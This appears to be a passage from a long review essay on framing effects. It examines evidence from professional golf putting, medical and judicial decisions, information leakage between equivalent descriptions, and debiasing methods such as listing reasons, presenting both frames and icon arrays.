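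Golf therefore tests loss aversion, which plays no part in the disease problem's reversal. Birdie and par putts also differ in more than description, because the golfer putting for par has already taken an extra stroke and has often reached the green by a different route. The outcome is putting accuracy rather than a choice between options. A gap in accuracy would show that par matters to golfers when only their total score should, but it would not directly show a failure of description invariance.

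### How much of the gap comes from par

Pope and Schweitzer analysed 2,525,161 putts that 421 golfers attempted in 239 tournaments between 2004 and 2009. Lasers had recorded the position of the ball to within an inch. Golfers holed birdie putts less often than par putts from the same distance, and the gap remained after they accounted for other differences between the putts.

| What the comparison accounts for | Shortfall in birdie putts holed, in points |
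|---|---|
| Distance | 3.6 |
| Distance and golfer | 3.6 |
| The same, plus earlier putts on that green | 2.6 |
| The same, plus the particular hole and round | 2.9 |
| The same, plus the area of the green | 2.8 |
| Pairs of putts from within an inch of each other | 4.5 |
| Only putts that follow a long approach shot | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The estimate also depends on the statistical model. A model that accounts only for distance gives about 2 points, the figure that Pope and Schweitzer use in their summary.

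Earlier putts matter because par putts are more likely than birdie putts to be the golfer's second on the green. On a second putt, the golfer has just watched a ball roll across the same grass and can correct for the green's slope and speed. In the closest matched pairs, golfers holed 88.0% of par putts and 83.5% of birdie putts, but matching putts by ball position doesn't account for what the golfer learned from earlier putts.

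The last row of the table is the most important check. Golfers can also learn about the green by watching their approach shot land and roll, and a par putt is more likely to follow a short shot from beside the green. When Pope and Schweitzer included only putts that followed approach shots of more than 50 or 100 yards, about a quarter of the usual gap remained, and it was still statistically significant. They note that the drop could have other causes, such as the smaller variety of holes in this sample, but the effect of par itself may be well under 1 percentage point.

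Nervousness is a less likely explanation, because birdie putts remained about 3 points less accurate when Pope and Schweitzer compared putts that would put golfers on the same tournament score. Golfers also played long birdie putts more cautiously. Their missed birdie putts from more than 270 inches (about 7 metres) travelled 1.6 inches less than their missed par putts and were more likely to stop short of the hole. This caution fits prospect theory's prediction that people avoid risk when pursuing gains, but it explains only part of the accuracy gap, because golfers also missed more birdie putts to the left or right.

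### Skill and competition

About 94% of the 421 golfers were less accurate on birdie putts than on par putts, and the size of this gap had no significant relationship to a player's world ranking (p = .90). But every player was a professional, and rankings measure recent success, not years of practice. The comparison therefore shows that becoming better than other professionals doesn't remove the gap, but it doesn't show whether becoming a professional reduces it.

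Among golfers who played all four rounds of a tournament, the gap shrank from 4.6 points in the first round to 2.1 in the last. Pope and Schweitzer suggest that by the last round golfers are comparing themselves with their rivals instead of with par. If so, a competing standard can weaken a label's influence even when skill doesn't. They argue that learning about the green could not explain the decline, but it might if golfers who have played the same greens for three days have less to learn from one more shot.

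Golfers may also judge their scores against their own expectations instead of par. On a hard hole, where most players take more strokes than par, a professional might regard par as a success. The gap was smaller on hard holes (2.3 points, compared with 2.9 on holes of average difficulty). But under this explanation it should also have shrunk on easy holes, where players expect a birdie, and it did not.

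Pope and Schweitzer estimate that golfers who putted as accurately for birdie as for par would save at least one stroke per tournament. They calculate that taking one stroke fewer per tournament would have earned the top 20 golfers of 2007 about $640,000 more that year, on average. However, they acknowledge that concentration may be limited, in which case golfers who tried harder on birdie putts might miss more par putts.

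### Later studies of golfers

Changing a hole's par comes closer to changing only the description. Elmore and Urbaczewski (2021), in *Loss Aversion in Professional Golf*, studied two holes that the United States Golf Association had changed from par five to par four for US Open tournaments without fundamentally altering them. Four strokes on such a hole went from a birdie to par, and five went from par to a bogey, but each score still counted the same toward a player's total.

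Golfers scored better with the lower par. *What Pebble Beach's Second Hole Reveals About the Mind of a Golfer* (Costa, 2019) reports an estimated improvement of up to 0.187 strokes per round at Pebble Beach and 0.220 at Oakmont. This evidence is weakened because par changed only once on each course, so the comparison is between older and more recent tournaments. Elmore and Urbaczewski adjusted for the weather and found no consistent improvement on holes that kept their par, which counts against better equipment as the explanation. However, longer drives may help most on holes of about 500 yards, where they can bring the green within reach of a second shot.

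*Loss Aversion and Learning in Professional Golf Putting* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar advantage for par putts among 104,281 putts on the 2020 Korean tour. From 10 feet, golfers holed 46.5% of par putts and 27.2% of birdie putts. When Lee counted only a golfer's first putt on each green, the rates were 55.9% and 45.9%, a gap about half as large.

These figures seem inconsistent. Lee also reports that golfers holed 78.7% of second putts for par from 10 feet, so the rate for first and second putts combined should be between 55.9% and 78.7%, not 46.5%. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Lee had no data on the slope or speed of the greens, and counting only first putts does not remove the effect of what golfers learn from a short approach shot. That learning seems to account for much of the gap in the American data.

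### Real decisions in medicine

A systematic review published in 2003 examined 40 experiments on how framing affects treatment and health decisions. People were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures as when they read mortality figures. The reviewers still found a framing effect in studies that were of good quality or involved actual decisions, but it was less convincing. Because they grouped these studies together, it is unclear whether real stakes or better methods explain the difference.

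Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, similarly found from 35 studies of 16,342 people that attribute and goal framing may have little if any effect on health consumers. Both reviews suggest that the most striking questionnaire results are a poor guide to how people respond in general. But the participants were patients and members of the public, so the reviews can't show that framing matters less when doctors make real decisions.

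There is less evidence on doctors' real decisions. The 1999 review of trials on doctors, *The Effects of Information Framing on the Practices of Physicians* (McGettigan, Sly and colleagues), included no studies of real decisions, and the 2022 intensive care study recorded predictions rather than treatment decisions.

Field studies usually gain real stakes at the expense of control over the wording. Golfers weren't randomly assigned to putt for par, and a larger sample can't correct for that. Pope and Schweitzer's first estimate had a margin of error of at most about 0.2 points, but accounting for earlier putts moved the estimate by a full point. Gächter and colleagues randomly assigned the wording, but they had only one decision from each of 120 people.

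A hospital could avoid both problems by randomly assigning doctors to see the same treatment results as either survival or mortality rates, then comparing what they prescribe. As with the judges, the wording would change fewer decisions when one option is clearly better, so a trial of those decisions would need to be larger. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the trial would need about 100 decisions under each wording if support for a treatment fell from 60% to 40%, but nearly 800 if it fell from 99% to 97%.

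## Tests of whether the two descriptions really say the same thing

A hospital trial of that kind could show that wording changes what doctors prescribe, but not that the change is a mistake. Under description invariance, a change of choice is a mistake only if both descriptions give the reader the same information. Most of the experimenters discussed so far assumed that logically equivalent descriptions always do. Some psychologists and philosophers disagree, and their argument has four steps.

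1. A rational person makes the same choice whenever she has the same relevant information.
2. A patient, judge or experimental participant does not receive a bare fact. She receives a sentence, which somebody chose from many sentences that would have been equally true.
3. She may reasonably draw different conclusions from different sentences, because the words are ambiguous or because the choice of words reveals something about the speaker.
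4. If those conclusions matter to her decision, she may reasonably decide differently.

The first step leaves invariance intact, so the dispute is mostly about the third and fourth steps, which experiments can test. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two descriptions "information equivalent" if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. In their view, a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are equivalent in this stronger sense.

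Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, argue that a listener can learn something from "90% survive" that they couldn't learn from "10% die", even though everything that follows from one fact also follows from the other. Experimenters can't give someone a fact without describing it. The listener therefore also knows that the speaker said "90% survive", which doesn't imply that the speaker said "10% die".

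### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

In ordinary speech, a number often means a minimum. Someone who says she has $20 for a taxi has not lied if she has $25. If people read the disease problem this way, the sure programme really is better in the version that gives the number saved than in the version that gives the number of deaths.

Suppose a reader takes "200 people will be saved" to mean that anywhere from 200 to 600 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that anywhere from 400 to 600 will die, with every number in each range equally likely. Her reading of the gamble is the same under both descriptions, because its only possible outcomes are that all 600 people are saved or none are.

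| Wording of the sure programme | Reader's interpretation | Expected survivors, sure programme | Expected survivors, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people will be saved | 200 to 600 saved | 400 | 200 |
| 400 people will die | 400 to 600 die | 100 | 200 |

A reader who only wants to save as many people as possible will now choose the sure programme in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. Treating every number as equally likely is an extreme assumption, but any chance that the actual number exceeds the minimum favours the same choices.

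The psychologist David Mandel tested this explanation in experiments published in 2014, which Yeo summarises in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*. In one experiment, Mandel asked 147 participants how they had understood the numbers. When the problem gave only one part of an outcome, such as the deaths without the survivors, 64% said they had read the number as a minimum and 30% as exact. The framing effect appeared among people who had read the number as a minimum but not among those who had read it as exact.

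In another experiment, with 228 participants, Mandel worded the sure programme with either "at least" or "exactly". Yeo reports that with "at least", 67.7% of people switched between frames in the usual direction, which is reasonable given what "at least" means. With "exactly", 73.3% chose consistently. If the same people answered both frames, as a count of consistent choices implies, some may have noticed the repetition and matched their answers.

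*Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) gives the share who chose the sure option in each frame of that experiment. It also reports the results of a version containing the word "exactly" that their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs in class every year.

| Experiment | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
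| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" (250 students) | 63% | 25% | 38 |

Mandel's 16-point gap is too imprecise to show that the effect disappeared. Only about 38 people answered each version, so the margin of error is about 22 points either way, and the true gap could be zero or as large as the 32-point gap with the original wording. The difference between the two gaps was not significant (p = .293). Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per version and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly" (p < .001).

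In *Framing Effects are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2015) used a more thorough method than adding a single word. They explained with instructions and examples that if 600 lives are at stake and 200 people are saved, the other 400 die, and then quizzed participants on this. Students and middle-aged adults who understood this still showed robust framing effects. The accountants described earlier, whose instructions also said that every number was exact, had a gap of 36 points.

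Chick and colleagues also doubt that Mandel's question shows how people had read the numbers. Someone who has just chosen the sure option for one wording and the gamble for the other may say she read the numbers as "at least" because that makes her choices look sensible. Her choices would then explain her reported reading, not the reverse.

How people read the numbers can also depend on the story. When Mandel described the choice as a result of scarce medical resources, most of the 97 participants read the number saved as a maximum. A reader who expects at most 200 survivors has a reason to avoid the sure programme in the gain frame, whereas people usually prefer it. A tendency to read numbers as minimums can produce or enlarge a framing effect in some problems, but the larger and more careful experiments show that the effect also occurs without it.

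Kühberger's related explanation is that the sure option is only half described. "200 people are saved" leaves out the other 400, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. He reports that adding "and 400 people not saved" radically changes the framing effect. However, the addition both settles how many people are saved and shows a loss to a reader who had seen only a gain. Either change could reduce the effect, so this manipulation can't show that people had misunderstood the number.

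### Deaths that readers add up

Ambiguity seems to matter more in the lung cancer problem, where the pattern is reversed and the survival frame favours the treatment with the higher immediate risk. Macchi and Zulato attribute this reversal to the mistake described earlier, in which readers add up cumulative deaths. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect each part of a message to add something new and relevant. A reader with that expectation may take each figure as a count of new deaths.

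Their third experiment gave 430 people in Italy only the mortality figures, in one of three formats.

| How the deaths after surgery appeared | Chose surgery | Said the numbers were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative: 10, then 32, then 66 | 17.0% | 51.8% |
| Additions: 10, then 22 more, then 34 more | 68.5% | 11.4% |
| Intervals: 10 during treatment, 22 from then to one year, 34 from one to five years | 59.1% | 10.7% |

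Participants also explained their choices. Of those who chose radiation after reading cumulative figures, 45% cited its long-term results, although its five-year results are worse than the other treatment's. In the other two formats, only about a quarter of those who chose radiation did so. Macchi and Zulato accept that some people may have invented a reason after choosing, but the format clearly changed what many participants believed about the treatments.

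The experiment had no survival version, so it did not measure a framing gap. The second experiment included a survival version. When its mortality version listed only additional deaths, 73.3% chose surgery in the survival frame and 71.1% in the mortality frame. The original descriptions did not convey the same facts to these readers. They misunderstood the figures, since more than 100 deaths among 100 patients is impossible, but someone who believed that surgery killed more people over five years had a good reason to avoid it.

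### What a speaker's wording gives away

A listener who understands every number may still learn something from the wording, because the speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions reveals something beyond their literal content. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

The standard example is a glass half filled with water. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) describes how McKenzie and Nelson tested it in 2003. Participants acting as speakers were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started full. Participants acting as listeners heard either "half full" or "half empty" and guessed how the cup had started. Those who heard "half empty" were more likely to say it had been full. The two phrases are logically equivalent, but a listener can use the speaker's choice between them to infer how the cup started, which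 neither phrase states.

Sher and McKenzie repeated the test with real glasses. They gave each participant one full glass and one empty glass and asked them to pour half the water from the full glass into the empty one. They then asked some participants to place "a half-full cup" on a marked square, and others to place "a half-empty cup" there. Participants who were asked for the half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment, so probably few were trying to decode the request.

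Speakers tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected. In one experiment, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. Among those who rolled three black and three white, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had one black side, compared with 36% if it had five. Three black rolls are more than expected from the first die but fewer than expected from the second.

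The same habit could explain many attribute-framing effects. A shopper who reads "25% fat" on a packet of minced beef may infer that most beef has less fat, while "75% lean" may lead her to infer that most beef has more. If she doesn't know how much fat is normal, it makes sense for her to rate the beef lower when it is labelled "25% fat".

Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. One group of students read that a basketball player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots and estimated the success rate of a typical player. The average estimate was 42% after "made" and 49% after "missed". The experimenters gave each estimate to a student in a second group. These students all read that the player had both made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, then rated his value to a team from 0 to 10. Those given an estimate from the "made" condition rated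 him 5.50 on average, compared with 4.46 for those given one from the "missed" condition.

Members of a third group each saw only one frame and rated the player directly. Their ratings were 4.93 and 3.42, an effect of d = 0.81, compared with d = 0.40 for the inferences alone. The two effects did not differ significantly, but the estimates are easily compatible with some other influence of the words, such as the pleasant associations of success.

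### A doctor's unspoken recommendation

A speaker's choice of description can reveal her opinion as well as her expectations. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe a research team to a supervisor. Half had read that the team was brilliant and took on very difficult projects, and half had read that it was incompetent, but the proportion of successful projects was the same in both cases. People were much more likely to report the success rate for the brilliant team. A supervisor who reads a success rate instead of a failure rate therefore has some evidence that the writer thinks well of the team.

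Gigerenzer (2014), in *Should patients listen to how doctors frame messages?*, considers a patient with serious heart disease who asks about an operation. To decide, the patient needs the chance of surviving without the operation, and neither "90% survive" nor "10% die" provides it. Gigerenzer argues that the patient sensibly takes the doctor's wording as a clue to it. In experiments with hypothetical scenarios, 80% to 94% of participants described the treatment by its survival rate when the alternative had lower survival, and fewer did so when the alternative had higher survival. He adds that some doctors may prefer to hint rather than recommend openly because they fear a lawsuit if the advice turns out badly.

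A small calculation shows how much a listener could learn. Suppose that a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that her doctor favours surgery. Doctors who favour it say "90% survive" 80% of the time, and doctors who don't favour it say so 40% of the time. (The 80% comes from the bottom of Gigerenzer's range, and the other figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, after hearing "90% survive" the patient should believe that the doctor favours surgery with probability

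(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%.

If the doctor says "10% die", the probability that the doctor favors surgery falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%. Suppose surgery is right for half of such patients and the doctor's opinion is correct 80% of the time. The patient should then believe there is a 60% chance that surgery is right for her after hearing "90% survive", and a 35% chance after hearing "10% die". An undecided patient would have good reason to accept the operation in the first case and refuse it in the second.

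The result depends on how the speaker chooses her words. A clinic that earns money from every operation might print "90% survive" in its brochure whatever its surgeons think. Both probabilities are then 1, and the update gives (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%, which is where the patient started.

| Who chose the wording | Chance of "90% survive" if the speaker favours surgery | Chance if not | Belief that the speaker favours surgery after "90% survive" | After "10% die" |
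|---|---|---|---|---|
| A candid doctor | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| A clinic that always persuades | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never used |
| Equally likely to be either | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |

A patient who knows that the clinic always uses the favourable wording learns nothing from its brochure about whether to have surgery. A patient who mistakes the brochure for the candid doctor's advice moves to 67%, and her belief that surgery is right for her rises from 50% to 60% without any evidence. The last row describes a listener who can't tell whether the clinic or the candid doctor is speaking. She should discount the favourable wording but give the unfavourable wording full weight, because the clinic would never use it.

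Yeo considers a harder case, in which a doctor sincerely believes in a treatment and uses the survival frame because it makes patients more likely to agree to the treatment. The frame would not mislead patients about the doctor's opinion. Yeo argues that using it is still wrong, unless other considerations outweigh the wrong, because doctors have a duty to give patients accurate survival and mortality rates, and the number itself may mislead. A patient who reads "10 die" as "at least 10 die" has a false belief even though the doctor's statement was true.

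The two frames can mislead readers by very different amounts. A reader might take each stated number as a minimum and treat every outcome from there up as equally likely. If so, "10 out of 100 die" means 10 to 100 deaths, with an average of 55, while "90 out of 100 survive" means 0 to 10 deaths, with an average of 5. Yeo presents this as an extreme interpretation and notes that nobody has measured how likely readers think the larger numbers are.

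The failed replications of Mandel's work weaken the argument, since the misreading may be less common than Yeo supposes. Yeo replies that a reasonable suspicion is enough when the remedy takes only a word or two. The doctor can say "exactly 10 die" or give both numbers. This seems like good advice for doctors, but it is not evidence that the misreading explains why patients respond to frames.

### Leakage in the disease problem

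Sher and McKenzie are more cautious about risky-choice framing, and say nobody yet knows how much information leaks there. In an unpublished experiment on the disease problem, they told participants both how many people would be saved and how many would die in each outcome. Participants said which programme they preferred, then described the programmes to a committee. Among those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

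If a committee member had no idea which programme the writer preferred, reading "saved" would raise her probability that the writer preferred the sure one from 50% to 63%, and reading "die" would lower it to 27%. The wording is therefore a useful clue to the writer's opinion. But most participants mixed the two wordings when they described the gamble, giving a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, whereas the standard problem uses the same wording for both options. Knowing the writer's opinion is also less valuable here than in the heart surgery example, because the committee member has all the relevant numbers. She has little reason to defer to the writer unless she thinks the writer knows something more or has better judgment.

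### Why experts should have less to infer

If framing effects come from people filling gaps in their knowledge, those who already know what is normal should show smaller effects. Leong and colleagues tested this on 364 people, many of them basketball fans, who rated a player who had "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. An expert would know that this rate is very poor for the NBA, the American professional league. The participants also took a six-question quiz on the league and rated a medical treatment described as "85% survive" or "15% die".

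| Predicted difference between frames, on a 10-point scale | No quiz answers right | All six right |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball player | 2.27 | 0.56 |
| Medical treatment | 2.46 | 2.38 |

Knowledge of basketball reduced the framing effect for basketball but not for medicine, so the fans were not simply more careful readers. The statistical evidence is modest (p = .036), and in a further analysis the pattern appeared only among women. The men showed no framing effect for the player, however much they knew. Still, the result suggests that knowledge of the subject protects people in a way that general training would not, since training in accountancy or philosophy doesn't supply a missing fact about an epidemic. A surgeon who knows the usual death rate for an operation has less to learn from a colleague's wording.

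Leong and colleagues suggest that physicians still showed framing effects in earlier experiments because short hypothetical cases gave them little chance to use what they knew. This may be true of some cases, but it does not fit the Geneva surveys well. The doctors there read the results for both the new drug and the old one, so they did not need to guess the benchmark. The effect was also the opposite of what an inference about the speaker would predict. Speakers in the experiments Gigerenzer cites preferred the survival frame for a treatment that beat the alternative, so doctors should have taken survival rates as a sign of approval for the new drug. Instead, they were less impressed by the drug when they saw survival rates. The earlier explanation, that the same change looks larger in small numbers than in large ones, accounts for this result without any inference about the speaker.

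### Is responding to a frame ever rational?

The information leakage account defends people who respond to frames on the grounds that the two descriptions gave them different information. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Rational framing effects* (2022), arguing that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions even when she knows they describe the same thing. His example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering the king. Bermúdez argues that each description brings out real reasons for or against the act, and that a good decision maker may need to consider it under both.

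Critics can accept that Macbeth has conflicting reasons without accepting that he may keep conflicting preferences. He has to choose whether to kill the king, and a ranking that changes with the description doesn't help him choose. It also lets anyone who controls the description manipulate him, as his wife does. Bermúdez's argument is more convincing as an account of how people should deliberate, by trying out several descriptions, than as a defence of whatever choice the latest description produces.

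Bermúdez's argument also offers little support for participants' choices in the disease problem. He treats that problem as a simple case of a frame priming a response, unlike cases in which people reflect on the reasons a frame brings out. Macbeth's descriptions, "murder" and "bravely taking the throne", differ in emphasis and moral judgment, so they are closer to the emphasis frames set aside at the beginning than to "200 saved" and "400 die".

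*On glasses half full or half empty*, a philosophical paper on the same dispute, argues that we must establish how a person could rationally interpret a description before we ask whether her choice was rational given that interpretation. This order is useful for judging the experiments on professionals. The accountants' instructions helped them interpret the numbers, so misreading a number as a minimum is a poor excuse for their choices. The physicians in the lung cancer problem had no such help with cumulative deaths, and some of them may have misunderstood the figures but chosen sensibly given what they thought the figures meant.

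The information a frame carries also depends on its source. If a colleague who knows the patient volunteers that "90% survive", her wording may reflect a real opinion, and a surgeon can reasonably give it some weight. If the same sentence comes from a hospital form that always asks for survival rates, it carries no opinion, because nobody chose the wording for this patient. A lawyer's wording shows only which client the lawyer represents. AI systems are less familiar sources, and someone reading an AI-drafted summary may not know what determines its wording. A professional who responds in the same way to all of these sources is drawing a sensible inference in some cases and making an error in others, but in every case the person or system that picks the wording has influenced the decision.

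Researchers could separate inferences drawn from the wording from errors by telling professionals, before they read a case, that a coin toss had decided whether the case would give survival or mortality rates. The choice of wording would then reveal nothing about anyone's opinion or expectations. If the numbers were also exact and the professionals had shown that they understood them, information leakage and ambiguity could not explain any remaining framing gap.

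## Experiments on training, presentation and accountability

When the wording of a report leads professionals into error, their employer can train them to recognize its influence, change how reports present figures, or hold them accountable for their decisions. Researchers have tested all three remedies, though mostly on students. Some remedies make a person's answers to two versions of a problem consistent, while others weaken the influence of the only version the person sees. The second effect matters more at work, where professionals rarely see a second version.

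### Training and warnings

*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports a study in Argentina in which 79 second-year medical students and 93 second-year residents answered the same questionnaire before and after a compulsory statistics course. The course lasted a semester for the students and two months for the residents. It covered effect size, probability and sampling, and the teachers did not refer to the questionnaire.

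| Question | Measure | Students before | Students after | Residents before | Residents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births in a large and a small hospital | Right answers | 22% | 61% | 16% | 26% |
| Disease problem | Framing gap in points | 11.4 | −3.8 | 17.2 | 10.8 |
| Drug described positively or negatively | Difference in ratings (d) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Answers improved most on the hospital question, which tests what the course taught about sample size and isn't a framing question. Answers to the two framing questions improved much less, and among residents the framing effect on drug ratings grew. Only about 46 residents read each description of the drug, so that increase could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the course protected them from framing.

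The paper concludes that the course reduced the students' framing effect in the disease problem and that the residents had shown none beforehand. However, its tests compared the answers in each frame with an even split instead of comparing the two frames with each other, which can miss a real effect. For example, if 50% of a group chose the sure programme in the gain frame and 35% did in the loss frame, neither share might differ significantly from an even split, even though the wording had shifted choices by 15 points. The gaps in the table, calculated from the published counts, show that the residents began with a larger effect than the students.

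Even the fall in the students' gap is hard to attribute to the course. No comparison group answered the questionnaire twice without teaching, and everyone read both versions of the disease problem each time, so practice alone could have made their answers agree more. Nobody tested the participants again later. The paper cites other research in which teaching adults to "think like a scientist" reduced some framing effects, so training may still work when it addresses framing itself instead of statistics in general.

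A warning is much easier to give than a course, since it only tells readers that the wording might sway them. Among the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman told to reflect, those who already knew about framing effects were no less affected, which gives some reason to doubt that a warning would work. A warning printed next to the figures might work better than general knowledge, but the reader would still have to decide which way to correct her judgment. Survival figures made surgery look better in the lung cancer problem and made the new drug look worse in the Geneva study, so a physician who knows only that survival figures can mislead can't tell whether she is judging a treatment too favorably or too harshly.

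### Listing the merits of each option

A more specific instruction is to write down the advantages and disadvantages of every option before choosing. *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008) tested this on 102 undergraduates, who imagined making three decisions about their own medical treatment. Students who chose without writing a list showed a framing effect in two of the three cases. Those who wrote the list first showed no significant effect in either.

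The result is promising, but the experiment was small. If the students were spread evenly over both frames and both sets of instructions, about 25 people answered each version. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a framing gap is about 27 points either way, so a typical gap of 20 to 30 points could easily fail to reach significance. The experiment did not include professionals. The students also listed the merits immediately before choosing, so the experiment can't show whether someone who had practised the method would use it unprompted a month later.

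### The order in which reasons come to mind

Query theory is one explanation of why a list might help. According to the theory, people often have no settled preference and construct one by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "Why should I take the sure option?" and then "Why should I gamble?" The first question brings more reasons to mind, because recalling one set of reasons makes the opposing set harder to recall. A frame works partly by influencing which question comes first.

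The bankruptcy problem from the experiments on judges shows how this could happen. Suppose a judge knows three good reasons for the sure plan and three for the risky one. If she reads that "$200,000 of the debt will be paid", she thinks first of the sure plan and recalls all three reasons for it but only one for the risky plan. If she reads that "$400,000 will remain unpaid", she thinks first of the risky plan and recalls three reasons for it but only one for the sure plan. The figures are equivalent and her knowledge is the same, but she uses a different part of it each time.

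*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of 27 papers on risky choices, choices between sooner and later rewards, and choices between options with several features. The frame had a moderate effect on the order in which people considered reasons (d = 0.34, 11,202 participants). The order and content of those reasons accounted for part of the frame's effect on choices.

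The most useful result for developing a remedy comes from experiments that had people think first about the option the frame would otherwise have led them to consider second.

| Order of reasons | Participants | Effect of frame on choice (d) | 95% confidence interval | Converted to percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 1,680 | 0.92 | 0.74 to 1.09 | about 42 |
| Reversed order | 1,720 | 0.39 | 0.25 to 0.53 | about 19 |

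The effect fell by more than half but clearly did not disappear. The starting value of 0.92 is well above the 0.5 to 0.6 typical of disease-type problems, probably because the 27 papers also cover other kinds of choice. The same proportional fall would reduce a typical gap of 26 points to about 11.

These averages pool all participants, so they don't show how much professionals would benefit. Query theory suggests that experience could help or harm. An expert knows more reasons on both sides, but if thinking of reasons for one side still suppresses reasons for the other, her extra knowledge may only give her more reasons for the side the frame made her consider first.

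Reversing the order also requires knowing which option the frame favours. This is easy in a disease-type problem, where a gain frame favours the sure option, but much harder with two medical treatments whose risks fall at different times. A hospital that assumed survival figures always favour the new treatment might ask its doctors to begin with the case against it. In the Geneva problem, where survival figures already made the new drug look worse, that instruction would add to the bias. Listing the merits of both options carries less of this risk, but readers can still begin with the option the wording favours.

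### Showing both frames

Another remedy is to give readers both descriptions, such as "96% survive and 4% die". In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton undergraduates both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. To test whether people who think more carefully are less affected by the frame, they also measured each student's need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

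The students' first answers contradict the idea that seeing both frames helps, even though 72% gave the same answer both times. When they had seen only one version, 25% gambled in the gain frame and 57% in the loss frame, a gap of 32 points. Of the students who changed their answer, three quarters switched in the direction expected from framing. The net gap across both readings was therefore about 14 points (21% switching in the expected direction minus 7% in the other).

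The gap was 32 points in the first answers and averaged 14 across the two readings, so it must have been close to zero in the second answers. The second frame had almost no influence because most students kept their first answer. Students high in need for cognition were more consistent than the rest (79% compared with 65%), but the first frame had affected them just as much. LeBoeuf and Shafir therefore describe these students' consistency as an artifact of sorts. They also cite an experiment that presented the two frames a week apart. Need for cognition made no difference to consistency in that experiment, perhaps because people no longer remembered their first choices.

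Philosophers' second answers also moved towards their first. The Norwegian professionals in Mayiwar's study read both frames one after the other, yet still took more risk when outcomes were framed as losses than as gains. Seeing both frames in sequence therefore does not reliably undo the influence of the first.

Printing both the survival and death figures might work better, because readers could compare them before forming a view. LeBoeuf and Shafir mention a 1988 follow-up by McNeil and colleagues in which scenarios that combined the two frames had some success. But the Geneva doctors who read every format answered much like those who read only about deaths.

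The order of the figures could matter too. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013), in *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, describe a pilot study of 64 Spanish students who judged a counterterrorism technique. Two of the four groups read both its success and failure figures. Those who read the success figure first rated the technique's accuracy at 3.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.01 for those who read the failure figure first. The difference was significant (p = .001), although one of the published standard errors is too large to fit that p-value and may be a misprint. If the result holds, giving both figures, as in "96% survive and 4% die", is still a frame, though perhaps a weaker one.

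### Icon arrays and senior police officers

An icon array avoids this problem by drawing every case as a symbol. Readers see successes and failures together in their true proportions, without wording that puts one before the other. In earlier health research, icon arrays had mainly helped people who found numbers difficult. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami tested whether they would also help educated professionals with long experience.

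The participants were 60 senior police officers on a graduate programme at the University of Cambridge, with an average of 16 years in the police. They read about an invented technique for predicting which known terror suspects were about to attack, then judged its accuracy and said whether they would recommend it to the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Half of the officers received the evidence in words and numbers:

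- In the positive frame, the technique had correctly identified 91 in 100 suspects who went on to commit an attack.
- In the negative frame, it had failed to identify 9 in 100 of them.

The other half saw 100 circles, 91 of one colour and 9 of another, with a legend explaining either the 91 or the 9. Each officer judged one frame and then, a week later, the opposite frame in the same format. The evidence came from Canada the first time and from the United States the second, so that the second task would look new.

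| Measure | Numbers | Icon array |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who gave the same accuracy rating in both frames | 37% | 90% |
| Officers who made the same recommendation in both frames | 43% | 90% |
| Effect of the frame on recommendations (d) | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Average confidence in the recommendation (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.7 |

With numbers, the effect on recommendations corresponds to a framing gap of roughly 40 points under the conversion used earlier. With the icon array, only three of the 30 officers changed their recommendation, so the gap was at most 10 points. The sample is small, but the benefit is substantial even at the low end of the margin of error (about 21 points either way) for the difference between 43% and 90%.

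Officers who remembered the picture from the week before might have repeated their answers. Half of the officers in the icon group saw the colours of the two kinds of circle swapped in the second week, and the results were no different, which is some evidence against this. The pilot study avoided this problem because each student answered only once. Students who saw the array rated the technique about equally accurate in both frames, but there were probably only about 16 in each group. Comparing only the officers' first-week answers would be a better check.

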